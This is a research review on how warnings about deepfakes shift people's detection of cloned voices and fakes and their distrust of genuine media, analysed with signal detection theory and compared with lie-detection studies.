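# How warning people about fakes changes what they detect and how far they trust genuine media

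## What priming is and how its effects are measured

Synthetic media are speech, images, video or text that AI has made or altered. Those that imitate a real person or event are commonly called "deepfakes". The FBI and Europol have warned about deepfakes, as Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) note in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, and Facebook and Twitter flagged misleading posts during the Covid-19 pandemic. Such warnings might help people tell real from fake, or they might only make people say "fake" more often.

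A warning can make people better at telling fakes from genuine media (recordings, pictures and texts that are what they appear to be), or it can just make them readier to call things fake. Both effects raise the number of fakes people catch, so telling them apart requires measuring how often people reject genuine items as well. People reject more genuine items if they have only become readier to say "fake", but not if they have become better at the task. This added distrust can help a politician dismiss a genuine but embarrassing recording, a benefit known as the "liar's dividend".

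Priming is anything that leads people to expect fakes. A general warning says that fakes exist, while a specific warning says that a given item or set contains one. For example, Lewis and colleagues told one group that at least one of the five videos they were about to watch was a deepfake. Showing people an example of a fake also primes them, as does asking them whether something is real.

Most detection studies ask every participant whether a clip is fake, and many prime them further. *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024) describes a baseline experiment designed to resemble most studies to date. Its participants were heavily primed. They watched five deepfakes as a warm-up, then judged 100 clips, half of them fake, with no time limit, and learned after each clip whether they were right. The paper puts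 typical detection rates for deepfake video at 65% to 75% and argues that these figures overstate how well ordinary viewers detect fakes, since they aren't looking for them and rarely encounter one.

A researcher who wants to study unprimed people therefore has to avoid asking them whether something is real or fake. Lewis and colleagues asked some of their participants only whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. This gives vaguer answers, since a genuine interview can also strike people as odd. When a study does ask everyone "real or fake?", the question primes even the unwarned group. The study then compares people who got only the question with people who also got a warning, so it probably understates how a warning affects someone who wasn't already thinking about fakes.

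### Four outcomes and two numbers

When people judge whether a clip is fake, calling a fake "fake" is a hit, and accepting it as genuine is a miss. Calling a genuine clip "fake" is a false positive, and accepting it as genuine is a correct acceptance. Two rates fully describe performance. The hit rate *H* is the share of fakes that people call fake, and the false-positive rate *F* is the share of genuine clips that people call fake. The remaining fakes are misses, and the remaining genuine clips are correct acceptances.

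Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, converts these two rates into a measure of viewers' skill at telling fakes from genuine clips and a measure of their readiness to say "fake". It assumes that each clip leaves the viewer with an impression of how fake it looks. These impressions form one bell curve for genuine clips and another for fakes. The two curves overlap, but the one for fakes lies further towards the "looks fake" end. The viewer picks a cut-off point and says "fake" whenever the impression lies beyond it.

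Nobody can observe the curves or the cut-off directly. What a researcher has is *H* and *F*, and a function called *z* leads back from them to the picture. It takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve that has this proportion of the curve below it, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1, *z*(16%) is about −1 and *z*(5%) is about −1.64. Then:

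d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

c = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It is zero for anyone who calls fakes and genuine clips "fake" equally often, whether 5% or 95% of the time. The threshold, c (many papers say "criterion"), is the position of the cut-off. It is zero when the cut-off lies halfway between the peaks, positive when the viewer needs more evidence than this midpoint to say "fake", and negative when the viewer needs less. Lowering the threshold raises both hits and false positives without changing d′.

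In the baseline experiment of Josephs and colleagues, viewers called 73% of the fakes and 28% of the genuine clips fake. Their average d′ was 1.29 and their average c was −0.01, so they could see a fair amount and leaned neither way. (When only a fifth of the clips were fake, hits dropped to 55%, mostly because viewers raised their threshold.)

The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same width. If fakes vary more than genuine clips in how fake they look, which is plausible when some are crude and others nearly perfect, a change of threshold alone will also shift the calculated d′ a little. A slight rise in d′ after a warning is therefore weak evidence of better detection. Another problem is that *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%, and some participants do catch every fake. Josephs and colleagues used a common remedy, adding half a case to each of the four counts before calculating.

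### How a moved threshold can pass for better detection

Many studies report accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct. Suppose viewers with a d′ of 1 hear a warning that teaches them nothing about what fakes look like. Their d′ stays at 1, but they become more suspicious, and their false-positive rate rises from 5% to 16%. The formulas then determine the other measures from d′ and the false-positive rate.

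| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 16% |
| Hit rate | 26% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Threshold (c) | 1.14 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy when half the clips are fake | 60% | 67% |
| Accuracy when 1% of the clips are fake | 94% | 84% |

On a test where half the clips are fake, the warning raises accuracy by about seven points and nearly doubles the number of fakes viewers catch, although they are no better at telling fake from genuine. The gain arises entirely because they started with a very high threshold for calling a clip fake and so missed most fakes. With this many fakes in the test, almost any increase in suspicion improves their score. Accuracy peaks at c = 0, where a viewer with a d′ of 1 gets 69% right, and falls if suspicion increases further. At a false-positive rate of 50% and a hit rate of 84%, it is back at 67%. A viewer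 who wrongly rejects one genuine clip in six can therefore have the same 67% accuracy as one who rejects half of them.

The bottom row of the table differs from the one above it only in the base rate, the share of items that are fake. Experimenters like a base rate of one half because it gives them equal numbers of judgments of fake and genuine items. Josephs and colleagues point out that fakes are rare in ordinary browsing, and a low base rate changes the calculated results a great deal.

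In a hypothetical set of 1,000 clips, 10 are fake. Before the warning, the viewers catch 2 or 3 of the fakes and wrongly reject about 50 of the 990 genuine clips. After it, they catch 5 fakes but wrongly reject about 158 genuine clips, over 100 more than before.

It also makes each verdict of "fake" less trustworthy. If *b* is the base rate, the share of "fake" verdicts that are right is

*Hb* / [*Hb* + *F*(1 − *b*)]

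which is Bayes' rule, and Lewis and colleagues build their model of warnings on it. Here the share drops from about 5% to about 3%. On a half-fake test it would drop too, from 84% to 76%, but hardly anyone would be alarmed by that.

A lower threshold for calling something fake can be sensible, depending on how common fakes are and how much harm each kind of error does. A bank clerk about to wire a large sum on the strength of a phone call may be right to make a hundred needless checks to catch two frauds. A voter who dismisses a hundred genuine news clips to avoid two fakes probably loses more than they gain. But a lower threshold is not evidence that people have learned to recognize fakes, and an accuracy score from a test in which half the items are fake does not distinguish a lower threshold from a better ability to recognize them.

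### What happened when lie detectors became suspicious

Psychologists studying lie detection ran into the same problem decades ago. In a typical experiment, people watch or listen to strangers and judge whether each is lying or telling the truth. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

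If a lie counts as the fake, those averages mean a hit rate of 47% and a false-positive rate of 39%. The formulas then give a d′ of only about 0.2 and a c of about 0.2, a slight lean towards belief. These estimates are rough because they come from averages over very different studies. Bond and DePaulo also compared the studies with one another and found that where judges caught more of the lies, they recognized fewer of the truths, with a correlation of −0.53. The studies differed mainly in how suspicious their judges were, and much less in how well the judges could tell a lie from a truth. Nearly all of these experiments had the convenient base rate of 50%, with 343 of the 384 groups of judges seeing exactly half lies and half truths.

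The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) that people lean towards belief because they normally presume a speaker is honest without thinking about it. He calls this presumption the truth-default and argues that people abandon it only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, a shifty manner, or a warning from a third party.

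Evidence comes from experiments in which David Clare exposed people to true and false statements, some plausible and some not, face to face or on video. Some participants wrote down what they had been thinking before anyone raised the subject of honesty, and fewer than 5% of them mentioned it. The true figure may be higher, since people do not write down every passing thought, but it would have to be much higher to cast doubt on the theory. Levine gives a more everyday example in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021). Psychologists often plant assistants who pose as fellow participants, and real participants almost never suspect them. Their accuracy at spotting this lie is close to zero, far below the 54% found in laboratory tests, because no one has asked them to look for it.

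Levine regards the default of believing others as sensible because most of what people say to each other is honest. Overall accuracy is the accuracy on truths times the share of messages that are true, plus the accuracy on lies times the share that are lies. Bond and DePaulo's figures are 61% for truths and 47% for lies. At a base rate of nine honest messages in ten, someone who judges each message with those accuracies would be right about 60% of the time. Someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time but would fall for every lie.

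McCornack and Levine (1990) tested suspicion on 107 unmarried couples, hoping to find that forewarned partners were better at detecting each other's lies. Under certain conditions, they were substantially better. By Levine's account, though, even participants in the high-suspicion condition still believed more than they doubted.

Levine later read such findings differently, writing in the 2021 commentary that suspicion lowers accuracy on truths and raises it on lies, and that the gains and losses average out. In signal detection terms, that is mostly a lower threshold with little or no gain in d′. Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) reviewed these experiments in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* and found that suspicion consistently made people believe fewer statements, but its effect on accuracy varied from study to study, and some studies showed none. One reason they suggest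 is that a study that does not score truths and lies separately can miss two opposite effects that cancel out.

Their own experiments went further and found that distrust made people worse at telling liars from truth-tellers. Students watched eight video fragments of both while either squinting, to induce distrust, or opening their eyes wide, to induce trust. The squinters rated the truth-tellers as more deceitful than the liars. Levine does not believe this result. He argues that people would do much worse than chance only if they relied on signs that point strongly the wrong way, and the signs people actually use, such as blinking or looking away, are merely useless. He suspects that the speakers in the videos were unusual, which seems the likelier explanation given how few there were. The safer reading of this literature is that suspicion usually does little to improve or worsen people's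 ability to tell lies from truth.

Research on the police supports that reading. *He's guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002) used signal detection measures to examine how training and experience affect lie detection. Neither improved discrimination, but both appeared to make people more likely to answer "deceit". In a later study, *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005), students and police investigators judged ten confessions by prison inmates, five of them invented for the study. The investigators were too ready to accept the confessions as true. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that half of the confessions were false. After this warning, the investigators' bias disappeared, but their accuracy did not improve.

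### Where the comparison with lies may break down

Levine's theory contains two thresholds, and c corresponds only to the second. It takes relatively little to make a person suspicious. Only then do they weigh the evidence, and it takes more to convince them that they are hearing a lie. The formulas for d′ and c describe someone who is already judging whether something is fake. If an unprimed person has not considered that question, c does not apply to them, and a hit rate near zero among such people does not show how well they could detect a fake if they tried. A warning makes them consider the question, which could greatly increase their hits even if the same warning would only lower the threshold of people who were already considering it.

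Street (2015) disputes the idea of a default. He argues that when people have few reliable signs of lying to go on, they make an informed guess from the context, usually that the speaker is honest. A warning would then be one more fact about the context, and people with nothing better to go on would be right to rely on it. Both theories predict that warned people believe less. They differ on how people judge when they have had no warning, and researchers cannot settle this by asking every participant "real or fake?"

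Levine (2026) has since applied the theory to AI and misinformation in *Automated Trust*, starting with students who hand in references that an AI system made up. However, the theory doesn't automatically apply to synthetic media, because a cloned voice can read out a true sentence and a genuine recording can contain a lie. More importantly for warnings, a liar's manner gives almost no sign of the lie, whereas a deepfake may have visible or audible flaws. Viewers in the baseline experiment of Josephs and colleagues had an average d′ of 1.29, several times the roughly 0.2 that Bond and DePaulo's averages imply for lies. A warned viewer who looks harder at a video may therefore find clues that a suspicious judge of lies would not, at least while fakes still have flaws.

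## A cloned voice in a guessing game: listeners who were not warned

Malinka, Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic put a cloned voice into an ordinary exchange of voice messages to see whether people who weren't expecting a fake would notice it. One of the 31 participants did, and 26 picked out the clone once they knew it was there. In *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition* (2024), they conclude that knowing about a fake in advance makes a large difference to whether people recognize it. That may well be true, but the two tasks were so different that the gap between the figures is weak evidence for it.

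The experiment began as a bachelor's thesis, *Assessing the Human Ability to Recognize Synthetic Speech* (Prudký, 2023), which includes the full text of the messages and questions. *Assessing the Human Ability to Recognize Synthetic Speech in Ordinary Conversation* (Prudký, Firc and Malinka, 2023) is a conference paper on the same results. All three publications describe the same 31 people, so they count as one piece of evidence.

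### The game and the clone

Prudký told the participants that the study was about how usable voice messages are. He asked them to play "Two Truths One Lie" with him over WhatsApp and to answer by voice wherever they were, even at work or on public transport. Each of his five messages contained three statements about a country, and the player had to say which one was false. He also asked participants to report anything unusual, which let them raise suspicions without prompting them to think about fakes.

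The messages about Spain, India and Argentina were genuine. The fourth, about Australia, was the clone, so players had already heard Prudký's real voice several times. He expected players to replay messages to find the lie, which would give them more than one chance to notice something wrong.

The team made the clone with voice conversion, which changes the voice in a recording into someone else's. A woman spoke the source recording, and a tool called YourTTS converted it into Prudký's voice. The team then removed noise, cut places where speech sounds rang on too long, and adjusted the pitch.

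WhatsApp shows the sender's photo beside a message recorded on the spot, but only a default picture beside an uploaded audio file, so the researchers played the cloned voice through loudspeakers and recorded it as a live message. In a trial run, the recording's background noise differed noticeably from that of the genuine messages. The researchers covered the difference by adding brown noise, a low, rumbling hiss, to all five messages, which made the genuine ones sound worse too.

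Twelve people who regularly work with deepfakes rated the clone on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Their average rating was 3.0 ("fair"), so the clone was of middling quality even for its time.

### What the players noticed

No one reacted to the clone during the game. One player asked to hear the Australian message again, then answered the question like everyone else.

Participants then answered a questionnaire that included, after some harmless questions, "Did you find anything unnatural about the voice messages you received?" One person was suspicious because the recording seemed artificial, but gave no details. Malinka and colleagues report this as a detection rate of 3.2%. Thirteen others mentioned poor sound. Nine people volunteered, in the questionnaire or in conversation afterwards, that a fraudulent recording had not occurred to them. They had concentrated on the facts and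 assumed the poor sound was normal.

The questionnaire then explained what deepfakes are, revealed the real purpose of the study and told participants that one set of facts was fake. It asked which sets they would say could be the deepfake "if you go through the conversation again". They could tick as many as they liked. Twenty-six people (83.9%) ticked only the Australian message, four ticked it along with at least one genuine message, and one ticked only a genuine message. In all, 30 of the 31 identified the fake and five wrongly accused a genuine message. Malinka and colleagues print this last figure as 23.8%, but 5 out of 31 is 16%. (Five out of 21 would be 23.8%.)

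Most of the reasons people gave were not about AI. More than half said the message was different from the others, and 29% said its quality was lower. Only 22.6% described something typical of a deepfake, such as a slight distortion or a glitch in the last word of a sentence.

### Did they miss the sound or explain it away?

Malinka and colleagues compare the result to the "Monkey Business Illusion", in which people counting passes in a ball game overlook a person in a gorilla suit. By this account, the players were so absorbed in the facts that they ignored the voice.

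The nine comments suggest instead that at least some players noticed the poor sound but had an innocent explanation for it, since voice messages often sound bad. These players seem to have had no reason to treat bad sound as a sign of fakery.

The experiment shows people putting bad sound down to ordinary causes, but not how many of them heard the clone's particular flaws and dismissed those. Malinka and colleagues treat the 13 complaints as complaints about the cloned message, but the question was about the messages in general. All the messages had brown noise in the background, and they attribute the complaints to that noise. Prudký adds that the noise was barely audible on an iPhone 11 but bothered many participants, perhaps because some devices filter it out better than others. Some of the 13 may therefore have heard nothing unusual in the clone.

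A warning would work differently under the two explanations. If people fail to listen to the voice, a warning can make them listen and pick up information they would have missed, which would raise their sensitivity (d′). If they hear the flaws but explain them away, a warning mainly changes how they interpret the same sound. They would then become suspicious of genuine recordings that sound bad, as many phone calls do.

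Prudký's data offer weak evidence of this second effect. All five people who called a genuine message fake were among the 13, out of 31, who had complained about the sound earlier in the questionnaire. If the complaints were unrelated to these mistakes, this would happen less than 1% of the time. But the pattern was found after the fact in a very small group.

Four of the five also worked in IT. Prudký found that the IT workers were more cautious and listened for supposed signs of synthetic speech, such as monotone delivery or jumps in intonation, while others picked the message that sounded different. All five participants who had never heard of deepfakes gave exactly the right answer, compared with four of the six who said they were actively interested in the subject.

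### Why the two percentages can't be compared

The 3.2% are players who thought of an artificial voice unprompted and considered it worth mentioning. The 83.9% figure comes from an easier task, in which the same players knew that one of five messages was fake and had to pick it out. They hardly had to decide how strange a message must sound before they would call it fake. They could pick the strangest of the five even if it was only slightly strange and they would never have called any of the messages fake on its own. Guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

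The gap between 3.2% and 84% doesn't show whether listeners became better at hearing the fake. Under signal detection theory, if everyone had simply chosen the message that sounded most fake, being right 84% of the time would require a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.25. A listener with the same d′ would report a fake only 3.2% of the time if they needed overwhelming evidence before speaking up (a criterion, c, of about 3). Both percentages could therefore come from people whose ability to hear the difference never changed. They could equally come from people who paid no attention to the voice at first and heard more later.

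Listeners could also replay the messages when they made their second judgment. The messages were still in the chat, and the researchers invited people in the questionnaire to go back to them. By then, listeners no longer had a quiz to solve. Some would probably have noticed more the second time even if nobody had mentioned a fake. To isolate the effect of the warning, the researchers would have needed another group that listened again without being warned.

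The researchers also had no group that received five genuine messages. Such a group would have shown how many people complain about the sound even when no message is cloned. If the researchers had then told this group that one message was fake, most would presumably have picked one, and their reasons might have sounded just as convincing. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much the comments about "lower quality" and "different intonation" reflect what people heard rather than what they had just learned.

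Chance alone can't explain the gap, even with only 31 people. The 95% confidence interval for the unprompted figure runs up to about 17%, and the one for the later figure runs down to about 66%. A bigger limitation than the sample size is that everyone judged the same recording. A much better clone could have brought the later figure close to the level expected from guessing while leaving the unprompted figure near zero, and a much worse one might have made people speak up during the game.

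The participants were also not typical targets of fraud. Prudký recruited them mainly from former colleagues, classmates and other contacts. More than 130 people opened the sign-up form, but most did not complete it. The average age was 22, and 42% worked in IT. Those who knew Prudký may have noticed more easily that something was wrong with his voice, but they also had more reason to trust him. None of the participants had anything to lose in a geography quiz. Prudký suggests that people would be more careful if the conversation turned to money, but he could not test this for ethical reasons.

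Despite all this, Malinka and colleagues list their 3.2% in the same table column as the accuracies of 73% and 80% that earlier studies found among alerted listeners. Those studies asked people to judge recordings, whereas the 3.2% is the share of listeners who brought up artificial speech unprompted, so "rate of spontaneous suspicion" would be a better name for it. The figure is still informative, because Prudký had explicitly asked these listeners to report anything odd, and almost none of them thought of a fake when they heard a mediocre clone of a voice they had just been listening to.

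The participants may have drawn the wrong lesson. None had raised the alarm when they heard the cloned voice, yet sixteen became more confident that they could detect a voice deepfake. The group's average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.29 before the reveal to 2.94 at the end.

### Simulated scam calls

What unwarned listeners notice matters most in voice phishing, or "vishing", where a caller tries to trick someone into giving up money or secrets. Two studies from 2026 tested people on simulated scam calls, but neither shows what listeners notice when nothing has made them think of AI.

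Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 Americans 16 short clips of the openings of bank, tax, lottery and prize scams. Two men recorded half of the clips. Stock voices from a commercial speech service, not clones of real people, read the same scripts for the other half. The listeners were fully alerted, since they were told in the consent form that they would hear both AI and human voices, and had to say after each clip which they had heard.

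The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which Bhatti and colleagues describe as worse than guessing. But the researchers counted "unsure" answers as wrong. If a quarter of the answers were "unsure" and listeners guessed on the rest, the expected score would be 37.5%. The more useful result is a d′ of about zero, which means that the listeners could not tell the voices apart. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips.

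Their explanations resemble what happened in Brno. Many took an "um" or a pause as proof of a human speaker, although Bhatti and colleagues had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice. Others found a voice too smooth or too clear to be real. Some decided a call was automated, whatever the voice sounded like, because banks often use automated systems. The listeners had no trouble hearing these features, but they were wrong about what the features meant.

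*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of what makes people go along with a scam. Its 4,100 participants, all American adults, heard a recording or read a transcript of a call made by a human or with one of several leading voice models. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might comply. When the caller posed as a relative in distress, up to 36% said so.

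People's ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than anything else, including how human the voice sounded. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone inclined to comply will naturally rate the caller as persuasive. Among scams that used the same AI voices, the odds of compliance were about three times as high for a request to donate as for a call supposedly from MasterCard, which is better evidence that the script matters.

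The survey also asked people whether the caller was an AI or a human, so we can't tell whether they would have wondered about this on their own. They identified about 70% of the AI voices but recognized the human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time, which looks more like general suspicion than skill. People who can spot a synthetic voice may still fall for a scam, because they may comply despite suspecting an AI, or the fraudster may be a human using a real voice.

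The participants in an older study did not know that they were talking to machines. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) asked 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and answer three phone calls. An AI system made all the calls, using a language model and a synthetic voice. In one call, it tried to obtain a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number. Most participants had instructions to protect confidential information, but nobody had told them about AI callers. They had, however, signed up for studies that may involve deception, which could have made them warier than most people.

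After the calls, the researchers first asked whether anything about the caller's voice or manner of speaking had stood out. Thirty per cent called it somewhat or very unusual, while 42.5% chose "pleasant and engaging" or "very professional and clear". The researchers then disclosed that the callers were AI and asked when participants had suspected it. In response, 82% said they had recognized it immediately or after a few exchanges.

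Some participants surely had suspected an AI. The system paused for about two seconds before many replies and sometimes talked over people, and one participant said that being cut off gave it away. But 82% is probably too high, because people who have just learned the answer tend to believe they knew it all along. The 30% may be too low as a measure of suspicion, since someone can recognize a machine and still find it pleasant and clear. Figueiredo and colleagues used no human callers, so neither figure has a false-positive rate. Some participants might have found a hesitant stranger reading from a script just as unusual, and if they were then told that the stranger was an AI, they might have remembered suspecting it.

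## Listeners asked to find cloned voices: how often they reject real ones

Participants in most studies of synthetic speech know that some recordings are fake, so their answers show how alerted listeners judge real voices. In the larger studies, they typically reject about a third of real recordings, but the figure ranges from 3% to 44% depending on the recordings and how rejections are counted.

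### What the 73% figure measures

Mai, Bray and colleagues (*Warning*, 2023) recruited 529 people fluent in English or Mandarin. About half heard 20 clips one at a time and called each real or fake. They caught 73% of the fakes, the figure given in the abstract, but also called 32% of the genuine clips fake, so they were right about 70% of the time overall. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 1.07 and a threshold (c) of −0.08. English and Mandarin listeners did about equally well.

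One woman had read all the genuine English clips, and another had read all the genuine Mandarin ones. The fakes were the same sentences in the same two voices, made with a speech synthesiser called VITS. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that VITS was already behind the best systems of the time.

They suspect that listeners rejected so many genuine clips partly because the briefing had made them sceptical. They may be right, but a listener with the same d′ and a neutral threshold would still have rejected 30%. Still, the briefing may have lowered the threshold to neutral from a much higher level, and there is no way to tell without an unwarned group.

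The other listeners heard pairs of clips in which the reader and VITS spoke the same sentence, and picked the fake. They were right 86% of the time. A listener's threshold for calling a clip fake doesn't affect this choice. Signal detection theory predicts about 78% for people with a d′ of 1.07, so hearing the real voice say the same words seems to have helped listeners notice flaws they otherwise missed. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because pooling people with different thresholds leads to an underestimate of d′ from single clips. Few people who get a suspicious call have a genuine recording of the same words to compare it with.

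Half the listeners also heard five labelled fakes before they started. This raised their scores by 3.8 points on a scale that weighted each answer by confidence, so that a confident mistake was penalised more than a hesitant one. Mai and colleagues also calculated the chance that a random fake gets a more suspicious rating than a random genuine clip, a measure that does not depend on the threshold for calling a clip fake. In the single-clip task it was 73.8% without the examples and 75.5% with them, so the examples made people only slightly better at hearing fakes, if at all. The comparison group was also primed, because its members spent the time listing possible uses for synthetic speech.

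### Newer clones

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used in January 2024 to fake a call from President Biden telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. After hearing two real and two cloned examples, 300 listeners judged clips one at a time, half of them clones. They caught 60.8% of the clones and rejected 32.6% of the genuine clips, for a d′ of 0.73 and a c of 0.09. They rejected almost the same share of real speech as Mai's listeners but caught 12 percentage points fewer of the fakes.

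In a separate experiment, 304 other people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. They weren't told that some of the voices might be AI. The typical listener said "same" for 83% of the pairs that combined a speaker with their own clone (rounded to 80% in the abstract), compared with 100% for two genuine clips of one speaker and 11% for two people with similar voices. These numbers measure likeness, and a clone can sound like a particular person but still sound synthetic.

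Newer data suggest that genuine speakers are harder to recognize, so someone who decides that a caller doesn't sound like the person they know may well be wrong. In *VIPBench* (2026), listeners identified a clone as the speaker it was copied from 59% of the time, but they matched two genuine recordings of the same speaker only 69% of the time.

### The same real voices among different fakes

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI voices could seem more human than real ones, as some AI faces do. They found no such effect overall, but their experiment also measured how often listeners mistook real voices for fakes. They mixed 40 genuine recordings of people reading a sentence with fakes and played them to three groups of 50 British listeners. The fakes were generic voices that ElevenLabs generated to match the speakers'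 sex and accent for one group, clones of the speakers for another, and both for the third.

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues later played the same genuine recordings and clones to 172 people aged 18 to 30 (*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, 2026).

| Fakes in the mixture | Hit rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c | Share of all answers that were "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
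| Generic voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 59% | 19% | 1.30 | 0.38 | 39% |
| Clones (Lavan and colleagues) | 42% | 38% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 40% |
| Both: results for generic voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 61% | 28% | 0.86 | 0.15 | 40% |
| Both: results for clones (Lavan and colleagues) | 30% | 28% | 0.13 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Clones (Ivory and colleagues) | 51% | 44% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 47% |

(Both papers treat a human voice as the signal, so the signs of c are reversed here. For the generic voices in the mixed set, Lavan and colleagues print a d′ of 2.93, which is impossible to square with their own percentages. The 0.86 follows from those percentages.)

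Listeners rejected the same genuine recordings twice as often when they were mixed with clones as when they were mixed with generic voices. Lavan and colleagues suggest that people start second-guessing themselves when the fakes are very convincing. The last column points to a simpler explanation. People answered "AI" about 40% of the time in all three of their experiments. Most of those answers were for fakes when the fakes were easy to hear, but they were split almost evenly between clones and real people when the fakes were clones. So false positives can double without anyone becoming more suspicious, because people can no longer tell which voices are fake.

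Ivory and colleagues also asked their participants to judge 40 faces. Participants caught 57% of the AI faces and rejected 26% of the real ones, with a d′ of 0.85 and a c of 0.24. Their d′ for faces explained only about 2% of the variation in their d′ for voices, and the link just missed statistical significance. Ivory and colleagues take this as evidence that the two skills are separate, but it is weak evidence because the voices were so hard to judge that most of the differences between listeners may have been luck, which wouldn't correlate with skill at judging faces. People who felt sure about faces also felt sure about voices, although their confidence barely predicted whether they were right about a voice.

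Averages can also hide people with very different thresholds. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the three people who routinely compare voices for criminal cases in the Czech Republic. With Czech sentences, one examiner accepted all 16 genuine ones but caught only 4 of the 16 that ElevenLabs had fully synthesised. The other caught all 16 synthetic sentences but rejected 11 of the 16 genuine ones. Adding half a case to each count, as before, gives the first a d′ of 1.26 and a c of 1.26, and the second a d′ of 1.43 and a c of −1.17. As far as so few sentences can show, they could tell genuine from synthetic speech about equally well, but the first leaned strongly towards answering "genuine" and the second towards answering "fake". Neither was highly certain of any of their wrong answers.

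### People and software make different mistakes

In *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024) had 1,212 Americans each judge 20 clips from one of three public collections of genuine and fake speech. They asked whether each clip was "human" or "computer generated" and avoided the word "deepfake", which might have biased people. Three people judged each clip, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

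On WaveFake, where one woman reads every sentence, majorities of listeners caught 62% of the fakes and rejected 23% of the genuine clips (d′ 1.04, c 0.22). The rates were 67% and 15% on ASVspoof2021, which has many unfamiliar speakers (d′ 1.48, c 0.30), and 76% and 3% on FakeAVCeleb, which has clips of celebrities (d′ 2.59, c 0.59).

Majority voting makes individual listeners look more accurate than they are, because one person's mistake can be outvoted. If three people each have a 31% chance of rejecting a genuine clip, a majority will reject it about 23% of the time. Mai and colleagues used the same woman's voice for their English clips as WaveFake did, and their listeners rejected 32% of genuine speech. The two studies therefore probably agree, although 23% and 32% look quite different.

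Warren and colleagues also trained four software detectors and compared them with people on the same clips. Of the 1,700 genuine clips from ASVspoof2021, people rejected 248 and the detectors rejected an average of 483. Of the 1,700 fakes, people missed 553 and the detectors missed an average of 276. These counts give a d′ of about 1.5 for people and 1.6 for the software, so the two were almost equally good at telling real from fake on this collection. The software was much more likely to call a clip fake, with a c of −0.21 compared with 0.30 for people.

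People and software often mistook different genuine speakers for clones. Both rejected 108 of the genuine clips, but one or the other rejected 623. A bank that hung up whenever either its clerk or its software flagged a voice as fake would miss few fakes but turn away 37% of its genuine callers.

Software can also do far worse on recordings unlike those it was trained on. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a standard detector flagged 19% of the genuine clips in one widely used speech collection and 99% of genuine air-traffic radio recordings.

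### What listeners listen for

Warren and colleagues sorted about 21,000 explanations their listeners gave for their verdicts. The most common, at 22%, concerned tone, rhythm and emotion. Another 18% called a voice robotic or unnatural without saying why. That impression helped people catch fakes, but when listeners described a genuine clip this way, they were wrong more often than right. Mai and colleagues found that people cited pauses, tone and intonation whether they were right or wrong.

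Many people treat an audible breath as proof that a voice is human. One of Warren's participants wrongly trusted a voice because it breathed, and another wrongly doubted one because it didn't. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, the worst-performing fifth of listeners relied on breathing as often as inflection, while the best relied mainly on inflection and paid more attention to pace.

Ivory and colleagues report the opposite, that listeners who relied on breathing were slightly more accurate. This is hard to believe, because they used Lavan's recordings, and Lavan and colleagues had removed the breaths from all of them. Ivory and colleagues also tested seven other cues, so the result may be a fluke. Lavan's team had also removed other mouth noises and chosen genuine recordings without stumbles. Breaths, mouth noises and stumbles help persuade listeners that a speaker is real, so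 their absence may partly explain the false-positive rates of 38% and 44%.

Flat speech can also make listeners mistake a real person for AI, as happened with several monotone human recordings in the scam-call study by Bhatti and colleagues. Many people sound flat when they read from a script, as call-centre staff often have to.

Accents help some speakers pass as human and hurt others. Some of Warren's participants believed that computers could not produce convincing accents, although one began to doubt this after citing an Irish accent as evidence that a voice was human. Lavan's British listeners found British voices more human than American ones, whether the speech was real or synthetic. An American caller would thus start at a disadvantage with them for reasons unrelated to AI.

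Real speakers seem least likely to be mistaken for clones when their recordings are messy. The study by Barrington and colleagues included six clips that every listener who heard them judged correctly. All six were real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and many "um"s, and five were unscripted. But background noise did not predict accuracy across the whole study, and anyone making a fake can add it. Barrington and colleagues instead suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, because listeners were more accurate on longer and unscripted clips.

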